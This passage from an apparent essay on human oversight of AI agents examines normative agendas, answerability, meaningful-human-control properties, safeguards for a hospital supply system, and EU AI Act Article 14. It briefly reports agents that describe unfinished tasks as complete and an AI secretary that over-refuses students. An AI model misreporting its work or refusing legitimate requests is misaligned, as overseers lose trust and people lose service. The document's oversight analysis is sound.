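Limits and supervision depend on someone deciding in advance what the system is for, what it must not do, and when it must wait for a person. Plan approval does not require anyone to make these decisions. Baum and colleagues, who imagined an AI secretary that turned away too many students, have made the philosophical proposal that comes closest to filling this gap.

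They start from a dilemma about the secretary, who handles dozens of messages an hour. If the researcher approves every reply, she loses the time the secretary was supposed to save her, but if she only looks at patterns afterwards, she learns about harm too late to prevent it. By then the secretary may have forwarded an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a reason, when the researcher would never have let it circulate so widely.

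Plan approval falls between these two kinds of review. The hospital reviewer decides before the system acts, and one decision covers 60 actions. But she can't see most of those actions, and a single plan is too short to show that a clinic is slowly losing stock.

Baum and colleagues borrow part of their solution from Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which comes from research on automated machinery. In this theory, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long because attention drifts, so Baum and colleagues move most of the human effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Managers delegate to employees in much the same way. But an employee picks up unwritten priorities from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she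 sees why something matters. Nobody can rely on either with an AI agent, so the person in charge has to write the priorities down.

### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written result a "normative agenda". It states the reasons and limits that apply to one use of an AI agent, in a form the agent can follow and the person can check later. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here with invented entries.

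| Part of the agenda | AI secretary | Hospital supply system |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes: what to pursue, and what comes first | Handle routine messages; protect the researcher's time | Keep every ward supplied, intensive care first |
| Authorisation boundaries: what the agent may and may not do | May decline meetings; may not send out unpublished work | May use warehouse stock; may not take reserved packs |
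| Considerations: what to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students have a claim on their supervisor's time | Rural patients should be able to get their medicines |
| Escalation triggers: when to hand over to a person | A student has had two refusals in a month | A site has lost a fifth of its stock in a week |

The considerations are reasons rather than fixed rules, so they can give way to other reasons. For example, the secretary may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Since nobody can list every such exception, Baum and colleagues ask the person to write down what she can and keep revising it. Much of what she writes down, such as her institution's confidentiality rule, comes from her role.

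The person revises the agenda in a loop. She specifies it, perhaps trying a draft on simulated cases, and then the agent runs under it. Afterwards she inspects the records for patterns. She may discover a commitment she had never written down, such as protecting time for students, or two conflicting reasons that she had never ranked. Other people can object too, including a student who kept getting refusals. She then revises the agenda and the agent runs again. Some of this may happen within a day, and some only when her job or institution changes.

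Under this scheme, people still approve the actions that set off an escalation trigger. If 1% of the hospital group's 720 daily actions did so, reviewers would have about seven decisions a day, and the 72 minutes they now spend on plans would allow ten minutes for each. If the triggers were sensitive enough to flag 5% of actions, each decision would get two minutes, which is barely enough to look up a donor hospital's stock.

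The agenda also needs mechanisms that make the agent follow it, because stating what somebody wants doesn't ensure that the agent will do it. Baum and colleagues list three kinds: training that makes the AI model responsive to the agenda, restrictions built into the agent's own software, and outside barriers such as monitors that halt the agent.

### Answering for the agenda

Suppose the hospital group puts its chief pharmacist in charge of the agenda and she writes a sensible one. The system moves packs out of a hospital, well within her limits. An hour later a coach crash fills that hospital's emergency department, and a patient suffers because the packs are gone. Nobody could have foreseen the crash, so on many theories nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues hold that the chief pharmacist still owes the patient an answer, which they call "strict moral answerability".

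Answering, in this sense, means giving one's reasons, which is different from deserving blame. The chief pharmacist owes those reasons to the people whose interests the agenda should have protected, even if she cannot reconstruct what the software did. The duty is strict, as some legal liability is, because it applies whether or not she was at fault. She might justify the transfer as the right decision, or concede that the limit was too loose but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known. She might also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the transfer did not cause it. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise.

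The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The chief pharmacist had no such opportunity on the night of the crash. Maximilian Kiener, one of the four researchers behind the proposal, replies that she had one earlier, when she could take precautions against such shortages.

Kiener's reply works for the clinician's precautions, but it is less clear that she also answers for the harm itself. If her precautions were faultless, she may have little left to explain. The patient at least has somebody to ask. But a person can owe an answer for software she never understood, so answerability does not replace the tracing condition.

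Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways for their scheme to fail. The rural clinic whose stock drained away can illustrate all of them:

- Specification failure: the chief pharmacist never writes down that rural patients should be able to get their medicines.
- Translation failure: she writes it down, but the software reduces it to "one delivery a week", which the clinic can receive while its stock keeps falling.
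- Compliance failure: the software holds the consideration in a usable form, but the system takes the packs anyway.
- Inspection failure: the records show the falling stock, but nobody reads them, or nobody could make sense of them.

The chief pharmacist answers for what the agenda left out and for neglecting readable records. The software's provider answers if the software distorted or disobeyed the agenda, or if its records were unusable. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, since one's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Baum and colleagues therefore expect an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This covers only who must answer for the harm, not who should pay compensation.

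### Where the proposal is untested

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and no experiment has yet shown that people who write an agenda for an AI agent control it better than people who approve its plans. Baum and colleagues themselves ask how people would write agendas in practice, how inspectors would handle a growing number of records, and when they would stop paying attention.

Inspection looks like the weakest part. The hospital system takes 5,040 actions a week. If the chief pharmacist spends two hours a week checking actions properly, at two minutes each, she can check 60. If 1% of all actions are harmful, a random sample of 60 has only about a 45% chance of including any of them. Over four weeks the chance rises to about 91%, but one bad transfer may look like an accident rather than a pattern. She could use software to search the records, but somebody would have to specify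 what to search for.

It is also uncertain whether AI agents can follow an agenda made of reasons. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when there were many other details. They also cite a 2026 study that probed working agents for faults and found 11 kinds, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems do not meet their demands, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until systems do. This follows from their premises, but AI models are changing quickly, and the evidence covers only particular agents.

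The hospital group also falls partly outside the proposal's scope, because it is an institution whose reviewers work in shifts. The proposal covers one person in charge of one or more AI agents. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share the oversight, or an institution in charge. Putting the chief pharmacist in charge brings the hospital group closer to the case the theory describes.

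Baum and colleagues discuss two further objections. One is that agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can create an illusion of control, because an organisation can produce all of them without changing what its system does. They reply that their requirements make the illusion easier to recognise but don't prevent it. A real agenda gives reasons, while a compliance document may only list rules, and real inspection looks for patterns in what the agent did. The person in charge also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. These differences help only if somebody checks for them. The hospital group could test its inspection by planting a false pattern in a copy of the records, such as a clinic losing 1% of its stock in every plan, and seeing whether the inspection finds it.

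The other objection concerns moral luck, the way our judgement of people can depend on events they did not control. Two pharmacists might write equally careful agendas, but a coach might crash near only one of them. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme moves luck without removing it, since judgement now depends on whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose. But both pharmacists are answerable, and a good excuse protects the unlucky one from blame. This distinction between being answerable and being to blame is sound, but a hospital inquiry may not observe it. After the accidents that Elish studied, the public blamed the person nearest to the failure before anyone had heard that person's reasons.

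### Four properties to design for

An agenda mostly concerns what a person should decide, but engineers also need to know what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that a design team can work on, and illustrates them with self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants.

The first is a "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify the situations in which a system ought not to operate even though it can. They point to aircraft software that blocks a pilot's commands if they would take the plane outside its safe limits. A hospital system with similar protection would refuse to take reserved surgical packs even if a reviewer had accepted the plan.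 This would protect against the reviewer's own mistakes, which approval does not. But moral limits are harder to define than a safe airspeed, and people would still have to decide when an emergency justified an exception.

People and software must also work from compatible assumptions about the task and each other's abilities. In a car, the driver and the automation might each operate as if the other were steering. In the hospital group, the supplier's engineer assumed that reviewers would correct low forecasts, but the reviewers did not know the forecasts needed correcting. To achieve this property, designers would have to decide who checks what and ensure that "spare" stock means the same thing to the reviewer as in the transfer service.

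A third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The hospital reviewer answers for 60 actions, but she has authority over only eight summary steps and time to check about three actions properly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager in a similar position, who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. A group can correct the imbalance by giving the reviewer more time and authority, or by making her responsible for less.

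The last property is a link between what the system does and the human decisions behind it. People making a morally important decision should realise it at the time, and an investigator should later be able to trace a harmful action back to that decision. A programmer who defines "spare" as anything above three days' supply may think of this as a technical setting. The property requires the group to tell him what the threshold means for patients and to record that he chose it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

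They believe that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. A system with all four might still fall short, and they give no minimum level for any of them. A hospital group therefore can't certify its system by checking that it has all four, but it can use the list to find out which are missing.

### Six additions for the hospital group

Some of these requirements can become software limits, while others need people. Koch and Wellbrock suggest sorting them by asking whether the software can detect the event before it happens, whether the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, whether there is time to step in, and whether people could later tell from the records if the rule held. A limit of 30 packs from hospital B meets all four conditions. "Treat rural patients fairly" is too open to interpretation for software to enforce, so the group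 would enforce a numerical substitute, such as a maximum loss of stock, and have a person check now and then whether it still protects those patients.

The hospital group could start by limiting the number of actions, the quantities, the medicines and the hospitals that one approval covers. This supplies the limits on area and scale that Article 36 and the ICRC want, and helps the reviewer foresee what she is accepting. But it causes delays on busy nights. If a plan needs 75 actions in two hours, the system reaches a cap of 60 after 96 minutes and must then wait or call for another review. Managers may respond by raising the cap so high that no plan reaches it. The planner could also stay under a cap on actions by merging small orders into large ones, so quantities need a cap too.

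An expiry rule would end each approval after two hours, or sooner if the stock figures behind it were out of date. This keeps the human judgement close in time to the action. But if a reviewer is 20 minutes late, about ten actions have to wait, so the most urgent medicines need a fallback, such as a fixed level at which staff reorder by hand. The rule can also fail unnoticed if a frozen monitor keeps sending its midnight figure with the current time attached, which would make old data look fresh. The software should therefore check when the stock was last counted instead of when the figure arrived.

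Neither limit lets the system respond to reasons that arise after the reviewer accepts a plan. That takes a stop control and somebody watching the system. Watching around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, compared with 8.4 hours a week for reviewing plans. It would be cheaper to give the control to pharmacists already on duty and have alarms alert them. But a single broken data feed might set off 30 alarms at once. Reid and colleagues call this kind of problem "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". The group should also practise using the control on a quiet night, to find out whether the ordering and transfer services stop.

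A better display would show the details and patterns that reviewers miss. It would name the donor hospitals beside each step, mark what has changed since the last plan, and show running totals for the week. If reading all this takes one of the reviewer's six minutes, she has 37.5 seconds for each step instead of 45, so the group may have to lengthen the review. The group should also inspect a sample of the records for patterns that the display leaves out.

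The group also needs advance notice of every change to a component service. Kang and colleagues want updates to follow a controlled process, with numbered versions that people can reverse. This helps somebody keep the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Notice alone could easily fail, since "more accurate overall" would have been a true description of the forecaster that caused the shortage of vials. The group would also need to run past orders through the old and new versions and compare the results. With five pieces of software each updated once a month, it would have 60 updates a year to test, which would take 30 working days at half a day each.

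Finally, the group should put one named person, such as the chief pharmacist, in charge of the whole system and train her for the role. Only this measure directly supplies the person whom the tracing condition requires. It costs part of a senior salary and the training of at least one deputy. It fails if the group gives her responsibility without power. If she cannot delay a supplier's update, or switch the system off at three in the morning, without asking permission, she should not have to answer for what happens.

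If the group could add only two of the six at first, the stop control and the expiry rule would probably be the best choice. They limit the harm from unforeseen errors, and they don't depend on the reviewer spotting a fault in the plan.

### What European law will require

The European Union will soon legally require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

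Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of such products. A system already on the market before the date for its category is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

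The hospital group's supply system is probably not high-risk, because it manages stock and is not a medical device or part of one. That could change if the group extended it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Article 14 is still a useful test of plan approval, because it lists what overseers must be able to do.

| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | What plan approval alone gives the reviewer |
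|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A summary every two hours, and nothing in between |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing, unless the group trains her |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | The aim of each step, but few of the details |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject a plan, but cannot reverse one she has accepted |
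| Intervene in its operation, or stop it safely | Nothing until the next review |

Plan approval alone would therefore not satisfy Article 14 for a system like this one. A provider could argue for less oversight, since the Act requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context. That might excuse a provider from paying for constant monitoring of bandage orders, but it seems unlikely to excuse having no way to stop a system that takes 60 actions between reviews, if those actions could endanger patients.

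Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal fits Article 14. An agenda would help overseers interpret what the system does, inspection would help them monitor it, and escalation triggers and outside barriers would let them intervene. They leave open who would have to write the agenda. The Act places the design duties on providers, but the organisation using the system knows its own priorities best. An organisation that substantially changes a high-risk system can become a provider, but it is unclear whether writing an agenda would count as such a change.

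Article 14 requires more than a stop button, because stopping must bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". Stopping is enough to make a spreadsheet program safe, but a hospital supply system that has stopped is safe only if staff can see which orders have gone out and place the remaining urgent ones by hand.
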